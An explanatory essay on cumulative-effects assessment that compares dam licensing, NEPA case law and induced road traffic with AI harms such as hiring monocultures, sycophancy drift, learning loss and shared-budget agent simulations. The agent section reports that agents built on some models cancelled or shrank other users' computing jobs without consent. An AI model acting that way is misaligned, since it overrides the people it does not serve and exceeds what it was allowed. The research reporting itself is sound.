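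*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It analyzes four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by having them play online games. The company's models made recommendations to 156 employers about 3.4 million applicants. It used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. Twelve of the games were the same for everyone, and pymetrics reused a person's results for any application within the next 330 days.

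Ten percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if the positions' decisions were independent. The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But when the researchers simulated people applying for a realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

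For comparison, Bommasani and his co-authors looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who failed everywhere was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

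That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who shared no software would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. The records are therefore strong evidence that one supplier's models often reject the same people, but much weaker evidence that sharing a supplier is the cause. They also don't show which rejected applicants would have been good at the job, so it's unclear how many of the rejections were mistakes.

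In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the second of whom also helped write the 2021 model, think that the worry about a shared model shutting people out of work is mostly misplaced. If 90 firms have one vacancy each and there are 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job however the firms choose. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up becomes the top choice of the next firm that uses the same ranking. A shared model therefore changes who is left out but not how many. It might even make discrimination easier to find and correct, since there is only one model to examine. They take more seriously the objection that a variety of equally good models would collect more information about candidates, though a single system that combined all of those models might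 do as well.

This is a good answer to the worry that shared models create unemployment. It is less reassuring if the same ten people are left out year after year, since long unemployment tends to damage health and finances. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places, and a benefits office has no set number of claims to approve. If five offices used the same faulty fraud detector, a family could lose all five of its payments by mistake, and no other family would receive them instead. The one-in-ten figure would then represent additional harm, not just a change in who is harmed.

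Pooling the results from all the employers can also hide harm. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The ratio between those rates is 0.90, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11 percent of positions. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

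So a reviewer needs the results for each position and a way to follow each applicant from one employer to the next. A supplier like pymetrics already holds records for all its customers, with a number that identifies each applicant, whereas a company planning a dam may be unable to see its competitors' plans. The supplier could calculate how many applicants fail at every customer they apply to and give that figure to each employer that has to write an assessment. The figure would still leave out applications that went through other suppliers.

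### AI agents that share a budget or a calendar

The hiring models never interact with each other, but AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by operating other software, increasingly do. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested groups of agents that each served a different person but all drew on one limited resource. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so a review that tested one agent with one user would have found little to worry about.

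In one set of simulations, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of computing jobs to run overnight. The agents shared a budget too small for all the jobs, so the jobs had to be prioritized. Paliskara and colleagues compared three arrangements: a single agent that served everyone, separate agents that could message each other, and separate agents that could not. They scored each arrangement by the value of the work it completed, as a percentage of the best possible result.

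| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The shared budget resembles the stream, but many of the agents did nothing. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Agents built on some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, several times per simulation. A reviewer who added up the computing each agent would use alone would have predicted a shortage but neither of these behaviours.

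Another set of simulations used a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to move another patient's routine appointment to a new time to fit in an urgent patient. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate agents did nearly as well as a single agent for three of the five models. When the facts arrived over several calls, separate agents did worse for every model. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6-sol, which succeeded 57 percent of the time with separate agents and 93 percent with one. Messaging did not always help, since Claude Opus 5 agents did better in the clinic without it.

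Clearer instructions could close the gap. After the researchers told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, separate Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the single agent. Only the separate agents received these instructions, so a single agent might have improved too. In the computing simulations, adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size.

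A fix that worked in one setting did not always work in another. In a third set of simulations, agents placed group food orders and made bookings, often before reading a message about what someone wanted. Allowing only a lead agent to check out worked no better than rerunning the simulation. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the Claude Opus 5 cases that had previously failed, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent.

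Paliskara and colleagues designed these simulations to create competition, and the single agent had the advantage of receiving everyone's requests. In real life, nobody may be in a position to appoint such an agent, particularly when the users are strangers. The results also can't show whether people with separate agents would do worse than people with no agents, who have their own difficulties sharing a calendar. But simulating a group of agents before release is far easier than building 20 dams to learn their combined effect on salmon. One run through 74 of the scenarios with separate Claude Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. A run that size is too expensive for most academic researchers, though probably not for the companies that sell the agents.

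## Baselines and time horizons

A reviewer who counts every dam on a river still has to choose a baseline to compare the river with and decide how far ahead to look. Suppose 100,000 salmon swam up the river each year before anyone dammed it, and 30,000 do now. A proposed dam would stop 600 of them, or 2 percent of the present run. That would leave 29,400 salmon, 71 percent fewer than before the first dam. A reviewer who uses this year's count as the baseline has no reason to calculate the 71 percent loss, and the next reviewer will start from 29,400.

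In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem shifting baselines. Each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody noticed the full decline. Willsteed (2017) reviews how assessors handle the combined effects of offshore renewable energy projects and warns that they can make the same mistake. Assessors have paid less attention to how effects build up over time than to how they overlap in space, largely because assessors lack historical data they can map.

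An older baseline doesn't help if the reviewer uses it only to measure the new dam's own effect. The 600 salmon are 2 percent of the present run but only 0.6 percent of the original one, so an applicant might prefer the older count. The reviewer needs to compare the original run with the run that would remain after the dam is built.

The historical comparison shows how much the river has already lost, but it can't show how much of the decline the new dam would cause, since warmer water might reduce the run anyway. To isolate the dam's effect, the reviewer has to forecast the river's future with the dam and without it.

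### Renewing the licence of an old dam

Past losses are easiest to overlook when a company applies to keep running something it has already built. In 1997, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses American hydropower, renewed the licences of two projects on the McKenzie River in Oregon for 40 years. One dated from 1911 and the other from 1930, and together they diverted water from 13 miles of the river. FERC's environmental impact statement treated continued operation as the "no-action" baseline, so any harm from running the projects as before would not count as an effect.

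Environmental groups and government agencies wanted FERC to compare the river with what it would have been like without the dams. California Planning & Development Report's *NEPA* (1999) describes how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the idea because it "defies common sense and notions of pragmatism". Fifty years of development had changed the valley's land use, water flows and fish species, so the dams accounted for only part of the difference. The court added that comparing the present river with a hypothetical undammed one would at best describe the cumulative effect of all those changes. An assessment of cumulative harm needs that description, which is a good reason to make the comparison.

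Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was much less tolerant in *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018), a case about dams on the Coosa River. FERC had concluded that a new licence would have no substantial impact on the river or its endangered species. Yet the project's own review predicted a 100 percent "take" of several endangered mussels (the legal term covers killing and harming), a large loss of native fish and long periods with dangerously little oxygen in the water. FERC had also left out decades of earlier damage and its continuing effects. The court cancelled the licence. *D.C. Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License* (Stanovsky, Gannett and Glick, 2018) reports that FERC had followed its longstanding practice of using existing conditions to limit its review of past harm.

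An agency could probably satisfy both courts by comparing its options against present conditions, as the Ninth Circuit allowed, and separately describing how much past damage had produced those conditions. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 handbook similarly recommended that analysts show how human activity had already altered a resource and, where possible, whether its condition was improving or worsening.

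The Council later asked for less. In *Guidance on the Consideration of Past Actions in Cumulative Effects Analysis* (Connaughton, 2005), a memorandum it has since withdrawn, it told agencies they could generally look at the combined present effects of past actions without examining each action's history. This sensibly saves effort, because a reviewer doesn't need to know which of 19 dams killed which fish. But the dams' combined effect is the difference between today's river and an undammed one, so a reviewer can't measure it by counting only today's salmon.

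Practice also varies between jurisdictions. *The challenges and opportunities in cumulative effects assessment* (Foley, Mease and colleagues, 2016) compares how practitioners work in California, British Columbia, Queensland and New Zealand, which have some of the world's most developed environmental laws. Practitioners defined an impact in broad and varied ways, which led them to set baselines, geographical scale and significance differently. Their methods also differed from what scientists recommend.

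On the salmon river, an assessor would report a loss of 2 percent by defining the impact as the new dam's own effect, or 71 percent by defining it as the combined effect of all the dams. Both figures are correct, but only the first is below a significance threshold of 5 percent. The comparison by Foley and colleagues shows that an applicant may have a choice of baseline, though it doesn't show that practitioners choose baselines to get projects approved.

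### Comparing each AI model with the last one

An AI developer that compares each new model only with the previous one will have a shifting baseline too. Suppose 10 percent of an assistant's answers flatter the user, and each release raises that rate by 5 percent, to 10.5 percent, then about 11 percent, and so on. If the company blocks only releases that raise the rate by 10 percent or more, all of these releases will pass. After eight of them, the assistant will flatter users in 14.8 percent of its answers, 48 percent more often than at the start (1.05^8 ≈ 1.48).

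Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful because most users will be switching from that model, and a sudden rise in flattery is easier to trace if only one release separates the two. But the company should also compare every release with a fixed reference model. Suppose each release flatters users 5 percent more often than the last. If the company blocked any release that flattered users at least 20 percent more often than the reference model, the fourth release would fail, because 1.05^4 is about 1.22.

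The Ninth Circuit's practical objection is weak for AI models. Nobody can recreate the McKenzie River as it was in 1910, but a developer that has kept an old model can ask it and the new model the same questions. The developer would also need to have kept the old model's standing instructions, and to score both sets of answers the same way.

A baseline for the users is harder to preserve. Suppose a school tries a new homework assistant in one class and compares the pupils' writing with that of a class that carries on as usual. If pupils in both classes already use other assistants at home, both classes may write worse than pupils did five years earlier, and the trial would show no difference between them. Like FERC, the school would be measuring change from conditions that earlier changes had already produced. Unlike a developer with an archived model, the school can't test the earlier pupils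 again, so it needs to have kept essays they wrote without an assistant.

### How much of a slow harm a short test can catch

Reviewers can also miss a harm by looking only a short way ahead. Curren, Fanning and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to incorporating social and economic factors into cumulative effects assessments*, adapted the survey by Foley and colleagues for managers of Canada's marine conservation areas. Of the 47 managers whose answers they analysed, 79 percent considered cumulative effects. Of those, 89 percent looked at present activities and 84 percent at past ones, but only 32 percent looked at future ones, even though the options included periods of less than a year. The survey is weak evidence about project reviews, because the researchers had written to 231 managers and most of those who answered manage protected areas.

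A simple formula shows how much a short test can miss. Suppose a harm takes an average time *L* to appear, and anyone not yet harmed has the same chance of being harmed each week. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and a test of length *T* lasts long enough to catch a share 1 − e^(−*T*/*L*) of the harm. If the average delay is a year, a four-week test can catch 1 − e^(−4/52), about 7 percent. The table gives the share for other cases.

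| Length of test | Average delay of 1 year | Average delay of 5 years | Average delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 months | 39% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 year | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years | 95% | 45% | 26% |

These figures are upper limits on what the testers would notice, because they would also have to measure the right thing in enough people.

The formula overstates the share of cases a test would catch when a harm develops in stages. A pupil might first stop drafting essays alone and only later lose the ability to do it. If each stage takes six months on average, with delays that follow the same pattern, the total still averages a year, but a four-week test would catch only about 1 percent of cases instead of 7 percent. It would catch no cases of a harm that never appears before the second month.

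If reviewers knew the average delay, they could correct for it. Seven cases in a four-week test would suggest about 95 in the long run if the average delay were a year, but they could be nearly all the cases there will ever be if the harm usually appears within days. The test can't distinguish these possibilities well, so reviewers would need evidence from older products or longer studies.

Short tests are especially misleading when a product's benefits arrive sooner than its harms. Suppose an assistant saves its users time from the first day and weakens their skills after an average of a year. A four-week test would record the full daily saving but at most 7 percent of the eventual skill loss. A short test could also underestimate a product whose benefits are slow, such as a tutoring program that frustrates pupils at first.

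### Roads that attract their own traffic

Road planners have made a similar mistake. When an authority widens a congested road, driving becomes faster, so some people drive further, travel more often or stop taking the train. Over the following years, people move further from their work and developers build along the route. Planners call the extra traffic "induced traffic". A forecaster who assumes that people will make the same trips with or without the wider road will underestimate noise and pollution, and will usually overestimate the travel time saved.

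British government forecasters commonly made that assumption until the 1990s. In 1994 an official advisory committee, SACTRA, concluded that induced traffic was real and that road appraisals needed to allow for it. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin, in *Empirical evidence on induced traffic* (1996), estimated that an average road improvement added 10 percent to traffic in the short term and 20 percent in the long term. On a road with 50,000 vehicles a day, that would mean 5,000 extra vehicles a day soon after the work and 10,000 eventually. A planner who counted only the short-term effect would miss half of the eventual increase.

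The American highway statement that left out roadside development had the same kind of gap, but there are so few audits that it is hard to say how common such gaps are. In 2006 Teena Reichgott, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, suggested a study to find out. The proposal, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts* from the association of state highway officials (AASHTO), was to compare predicted and actual effects, including induced travel, at 20 completed road projects. AASHTO now lists the idea as archived.

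Such a study would also have to separate forecasting errors from the effects of later design changes. Reichgott pointed out that agencies typically review a road early in its design, sometimes when the design is only 30 percent complete, and may then change the design substantially. If traffic turned out higher than predicted because the agency had added a lane after the review, the forecaster would not be to blame.

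AI assessors could make the road planners' mistake by assuming that people will do the same tasks as before, only faster. If a homework assistant halves the time an essay takes, teachers might set twice as many essays, or decide that essays no longer test anything and stop setting them. Either response could affect pupils' writing more than the assistant does, and neither would happen during a four-week trial.

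### What studies of AI users have found

Some harm to learning appears quickly if researchers test for it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe their experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group used only books and notes, another used a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a version that teachers had helped design to give hints instead of answers.

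The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the comparison group, who had used only books and notes. If the comparison group averaged 60 marks, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the comparison group.

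A school that measured only the practice scores would have bought the ordinary chatbot and reported a large success. The pupils who used it did not think they had learned less, so they would not have corrected the mistake. But the exam came right after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would grow or disappear over a school year. One short unaided exam was enough to reveal the gap, which a longer trial might never have found if it measured only assisted work. The good result for the tutoring version also suggests that the harm depends on how a chatbot helps, so a finding about one product may not apply to another.

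The evidence on loneliness and dependence is less clear. In a four-week trial of chatbot use published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation, some of them personal. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) report in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that these assignments had no significant effect on the measured outcomes in the updated analysis. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so heavy use might have made people lonelier, or lonely people might have used the chatbot more.

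Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial could compare ways of using one but couldn't show whether any of them was better or worse than not having one. It also lasted only four weeks. Its result is fairly good evidence against large, fast differences between voice and text, but weak evidence about a harm that takes a year to appear.

More recent research does report changes within weeks. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks of repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. They caution that the result applies to the people and the styles of response in that study. They also cite research in which, over a week, AI companions reduced people's loneliness for a while after each use. The same person could feel better after each conversation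 and still gradually find friends less satisfying. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens over a year.

Li and colleagues call the wider problem "trajectory neglect", meaning that people who concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time could approve all of them, yet over many conversations the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider other explanations.

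They give three reasons why such harms attract less attention. A gradual loss of confidence leaves no single dangerous answer for an investigator to inspect. These harms are also hard to attribute to an assistant, because a person who becomes isolated while using one may have turned to it because they were already becoming isolated. Finally, researchers must choose an outcome, a period and a baseline before they can measure these harms, whereas a test of single outputs often has a clear target.

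Theirs is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from social media. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that chatbots have the same effects, and that repeated use is not harmful in itself. People often use an assistant repeatedly because it teaches them something or supports them, and good advice is supposed to change what they do. To show harm, a researcher has to name an adverse outcome and examine whether AI use contributes to it.

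An average can hide harm to some people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Suppose a chatbot raises the well-being of 90 percent of its users by one point and lowers that of the other 10 percent by five. The average rises by 0.4 points, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would report a small benefit. But if researchers check enough subgroups, they will find one that appears worse off just by chance, so they should choose the subgroups in advance.

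### Setting a reference date and a horizon

A review can guard against shifting baselines by fixing a reference date for each valued component and reusing it in later reviews. IAIA advises assessors to match the historical reference point to the period the assessment covers and, where possible, to identify trends. For the McKenzie River, a 40-year licence would be a reason to look at least 40 years ahead and, if the records allow, about as far back. The reference date should have usable records and come before most of the pressure under review, but it doesn't have to represent untouched nature. An average over several years is safer than a single year, because an applicant could otherwise choose a drought year, when fish were scarce, to make the losses look smaller.

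Compiling this history separately for every project would be wasteful. Connaughton suggested that agencies with several projects affecting the same resource could prepare the historical baseline together and then refer to it in their own reviews. Schools could do the same by sharing the results of a yearly test of unaided writing. The first test can't recover what pupils have already lost, but it would stop the baseline from moving again.

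Assessors should state the time horizon just as plainly. A developer that has tested an assistant for four weeks can report that it found no harm in that time, and add that it would have caught at most 7 percent of any harm with an average delay of a year. Li and colleagues want providers to disclose the follow-up period, along with the people, patterns of use and product settings they tested. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a clean result for evidence of safety over years of use.

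Reviewers can't require every test to last as long as a harm might take to appear. Even a ten-year trial would catch only 63 percent of a harm that takes ten years to appear on average, and the product would be obsolete long before the trial ended. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that long studies are expensive and may delay useful systems. They would match the amount of evidence to the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a companion that people consult every day. For many effects, a short test followed by continued monitoring is a reasonable compromise.

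Relying on monitoring is a poor compromise if nobody can undo the harm it detects. Reviewers should therefore list hard-to-reverse effects separately and judge them by whether people could repair the damage, not by whether the company could withdraw the product. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT‑4o in about a day. A company might withdraw a homework assistant just as quickly, but that would not restore three years of practice that pupils had missed.

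Staggering the introduction is one way to get better evidence on such effects. An education authority could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its schools and make the others wait two years. If the loss of skill took two years on average, about 63 percent of it would appear in the first schools before the others started, and the others would provide a baseline that had not yet shifted, at least with respect to that assistant. If the assistant turned out to be good for pupils, the waiting schools would have lost two years of benefit. That loss seems justified when the possible harm is serious and extra teaching could repair some of it. Staggering would not help a mussel that lives in only one river, so reviewers would have to rely on a forecast in that case.

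## Which effects a reviewer must answer for

When several parties cause a harm together, the law has to settle who must study it. On a river with 20 dams, that could be the company building the newest dam, the authority that licenses it, or nobody. US law on this question has now changed, after staying the same for most of the past half-century.

### The American rule and its removal

The 1978 definition of a cumulative impact required agencies to count other people's actions "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" took them. An authority licensing a dam therefore had to consider the farms that drew water from the same river, even if it had no power over farms. The Council on Environmental Quality repealed the definition in 2020, under President Trump, restored it in 2022, under President Biden, and kept it in a 2024 revision. In February 2025, under Trump again, the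 Council withdrew all of its NEPA rules, effective 11 April.

Officially, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rules because it concluded that it may have no authority to issue binding ones, a reason that had little to do with cumulative effects. Its power to bind other agencies had rested on a 1977 order by President Carter, which Trump revoked on the first day of his second term. The Council received about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026 without changes.

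The Council's advice to agencies was less neutral, directing them to avoid the concept of cumulative impacts when they rewrote their own rules (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). The Department of the Interior did so in February 2026, when it dropped its requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

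Agencies may still study cumulative effects, but what they must study now depends mainly on NEPA itself, which requires a statement on the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". People who want broad reviews stress "reasonably foreseeable", while people who want narrow ones stress "of the proposed agency action". In May 2025 the Supreme Court favored the narrow reading.

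### A railway and the oil it would carry

The Uinta Basin in north-eastern Utah is rich in crude oil but has no railway. Trucks carry the oil out over mountain roads, which limits how much companies can sell. In 2020 a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, to approve an 88-mile line that would connect the basin to the national rail network and, through it, to refineries on the Gulf Coast.

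In its environmental impact statement of about 3,600 pages, the Board acknowledged that the line could lead to more drilling and refining but said much less about them than about the railway itself. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) quotes the environmental groups that later sued, who complained that the Board had considered the effects of extra drilling on vegetation and most wildlife only within 500 feet of the track on either side. That strip covers about 17 square miles.

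The Board approved the line in December 2021, and Eagle County, Colorado, joined the groups in challenging it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval. The judges reasoned that the Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits. They concluded that the Board therefore had the power to prevent the extra drilling and refining, and had to study them.

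The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the justices, held that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the one under review, particularly if it does not regulate them. The railway regulator is therefore not responsible for a new oil well, even though the well may be a foreseeable result of the railway. Judges must also defer to an agency's reasonable choice of which effects to analyse. They should cancel an approval because of a gap in the statement only if filling the gap might have changed the decision.

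The ruling concerns separate projects, so agencies may still have to study some distant or late effects of the project under review. The Court accepted that a review may have to cover run-off that harms fish many miles downstream, or emissions that drift downwind. A reviewer might therefore have to study what one power station's sulphur does to a lake 300 kilometres away, yet be free to ignore ten other power stations whose sulphur falls on the same lake. So the ruling hinders the study of cumulative harm much more than the study of diffuse harm.

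Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but used a different test, which was whether the agency could act on the information. In their view, the Board could not legally reject a railway over what other people would do with the freight, so it did not need to study the refineries. Where an agency could act, they would ask only whether it had a reasonable basis for treating an effect as too remote.

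The two tests give the same result for the railway, but they could give different results for a dam. The dam authority does not regulate farms, so under the majority's test it could probably leave out the water they take. Under Sotomayor's test, it would at least need a good reason to leave that water out, because it can refuse a dam if the river has too little water left, and it cannot judge that without knowing how much the farms take.

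It is less clear whether a reviewer must answer for the other 19 dams, because the same authority licenses them all. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) that an agency must consider several proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a cumulative effect on one region. Twenty companies that applied in the same month would probably get a joint study, but they might not if they applied two years apart.

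### The argument over scope

The effects of an oil railway have no natural end. The oil needs wells and refineries, which supply petrol stations and plastics factories, which have customers of their own. If an agency must consider all these effects, opponents of the railway can sue over any it leaves out. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), Schiff and Yates, lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, argue that agencies responded to this threat by covering every imaginable issue, which made reviews longer, slower and more expensive.

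The threat of lawsuits was real, at least for some agencies. Dobkin cites an estimate that opponents sued over as many as 31 percent of the Forest Service's impact statements, but only 2 percent of the Department of Energy's, and that the median case lasted 23 months. Opponents also sue over environmentally useful projects. New Jersey sued over New York City's congestion charge, which is meant to reduce driving, even though the environmental assessment ran to nearly 4,000 pages.

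Schiff and Yates also stress that the Board could not reliably predict which refineries would receive the oil and had no power to make any of them cleaner. Wells and refineries have their own regulators, who know more about them. This division of labour would be sensible if all those regulators carried out reviews, but Kranz and Perls point out that the Court offered no evidence that they would, and that Congress and the agencies may exempt more projects from review. Even if every regulator carried out a review, none of them would have to add up the results. That is why 20 accurate reviews on the salmon river missed the loss of a third of the run.

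The critics' main complaint is that the Court has changed the question agencies ask about an effect. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that agencies used to ask whether the effect was a foreseeable result of their decision, and can now ask whether they regulate the activity that causes it. Paterson thinks this confuses informing people with controlling events. In a 1989 case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court expected the Forest Service to discuss ways of reducing the damage, including measures it had no power to impose. Such a discussion can still be useful to the public and to other authorities that could impose those measures.

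Paterson tests the new rule on Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for Canadian tar-sands oil. The State Department had authority over only the border crossing, but its 2014 review estimated that emissions from the oil's whole life cycle, from extraction to burning, would be at least 147 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Under the new rule, the Department would have had to count little more than the emissions from building the pipeline and pumping the oil.

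The larger figure, 147 million tons, could far overstate the pipeline's own effect, which is the difference between emissions with and without it. Without the pipeline, some of the oil would have travelled by rail and burned anyway, and the Department commissioned a market analysis to find out how much. Attributing every effect along the chain to a project can therefore be as wrong as attributing none of them.

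The critics' best point is that agencies should treat benefits and harms consistently. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* observes that the Board followed the chain of cause and effect when it counted the railway's benefits, which included an oil boom. This suggests a rule with a clear stopping point: an agency that credits a project with the gains from extra drilling should also count the damage from that drilling.

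Both sides also proposed limits on what an agency must study, so they were closer than talk of endless scope implies. In their brief to the Court, the environmental groups, represented by Earthjustice (2024), asked that agencies study the foreseeable effects they have legal authority to consider. The railway's supporters wanted to limit the study to effects the agency has authority to regulate. Only the groups' limit would let a dam authority take account of farms.

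Lower courts have applied the ruling. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the ruling had overturned a 2017 precedent that required the federal energy regulator to estimate the emissions from burning the gas a new pipeline would carry. The ruling's effect on cumulative harm is less settled, because the Supreme Court never directly addressed the subject. Kranz and Perls say only that the decision casts doubt on whether judges will require a cumulative analysis when an agency's own rules do not.

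### Countries that still require the analysis

Most countries that require EIAs have provisions on cumulative effects in their national laws, but the United States no longer does. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the laws of 186 such countries and found these provisions in 113 (61 percent), including the United Kingdom, France, Italy and, at that time, the United States.

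France and Italy are also bound by the EU directive on EIAs, which requires developers to describe how a project's effects accumulate with those of other existing or approved projects. This applies even if the authority deciding on the project does not regulate the others. As the directive is worded, though, developers may not have to include a dam that a company has announced but does not yet have permission to build. Nelson and Shirley found that some national laws cover foreseeable future projects and others do not mention them.

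The laws also differ in when officials consider cumulative effects. In some countries, they do so during screening, so a small dam could need a full EIA because its river is already badly damaged. In others, they do so only once an EIA is under way, so a small dam that doesn't need an EIA is not checked for cumulative effects.

Nelson and Shirley think poor implementation has probably kept many of these laws from achieving much. But they also describe a case that suggests it can be useful to study things an agency can't control. An Australian EIA for a coal mine in an endangered finch's habitat drew attention to the fact that others were clearing vegetation, which had already caused the bird to decline and which other environmental laws had failed to stop. Once people know about a cause that nobody regulates, they can ask a legislature to regulate it.

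### Joint effects between providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility similarly to the *Seven County* ruling. A provider's duties centre on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system will have to examine the foreseeable risks of using it as intended and of misusing it in foreseeable ways. But this duty covers only risks the provider could reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. The deployer has to follow the instructions and, in some cases, assess how its own use would affect people's rights.

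Suppose the three government offices that pay housing support, child benefit and disability benefit each buy a fraud detector from a different supplier. When a detector flags a claim, payment stops for two weeks while an official checks it. Each supplier reports that its product flags 5 percent of honest claims. Each office decides that a two-week delay to one payment is tolerable, which is true for most families.

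A family that relies on all three payments could lose its whole income for two weeks and miss the rent. As with the hiring models, the risk depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. All three will flag about 12 of every 100,000 honest families if their errors are independent, but up to 5,000 if they all treat irregular earnings as suspicious. No supplier could rule this out by redesigning its own detector, and no office would see it by studying its own claims, so they could all meet their duties without discovering the problem.

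General-purpose models widen the gap, because the provider of a chatbot often does not know whether its user is a pupil, a nurse or a landlord. The Act partly closes the gap by giving a company that turns a chatbot into an exam grader the provider's duties for that grader. But the company has no duty to find out how many other AI systems the same pupils use. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024) argues more broadly that current law lets harmful AI practices escape legal obligations by failing to consider cumulative effects.

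Justice Sotomayor's question, whether the reviewer could act on the information, would be a better guide here than the majority's. A school authority can decide not to buy another writing assistant, and whether it should buy one depends partly on how much the chatbots pupils use at home already write for them. It would be reasonable to expect the authority to use whatever figures exist on home use, although by the majority's reasoning it could ignore those chatbots because it does not regulate them.

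### Borrowing from environmental law

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, argues that lawmakers should treat some harms from AI as they treat pollution. Smuha separates individual harm from collective harm, which is the sum of many individual harms, and from societal harm, which damages something that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. European law relies heavily on injured individuals to complain. Smuha gives three reasons why they often don't:

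- They may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or be able to prove it.
- The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a complaint.
- They may have agreed to the practice for their own convenience, although other people bear the consequences. For example, someone may let an app collect data that later helps a political campaign to manipulate other voters.

Smuha proposes three remedies modelled on EU environmental law. Developers would have to carry out impact assessments that the public could comment on. Independent public bodies would monitor AI's effects on society. People would have rights to information, participation and access to the courts without having to show that they had been harmed themselves.

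The diagnosis fits diffuse harm well. A claimant who loses half an hour to a chatbot's incomplete answer has as little reason to sue as the power station's neighbours had for writing a letter. In Smuha's terms, a million lost half-hours are a collective harm because they are a sum of individual losses, but the remedies would suit them just as well.

The railway's opponents in *Seven County* had a public assessment, a chance to comment and access to the courts, which covers two of Smuha's three proposals. But they lost because the railway regulator had no duty to study the oil wells. Procedural rights let people enforce only duties that already exist. An AI law that copied these procedures without assigning responsibility for joint effects would do little for the family with three delayed payments.

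Public monitoring works better because it does not require tracing harm to a particular project. A body that tested pupils' unaided writing every year would notice a decline whichever products had caused it. The rule of law would be much harder to monitor because it cannot be counted the way salmon can.

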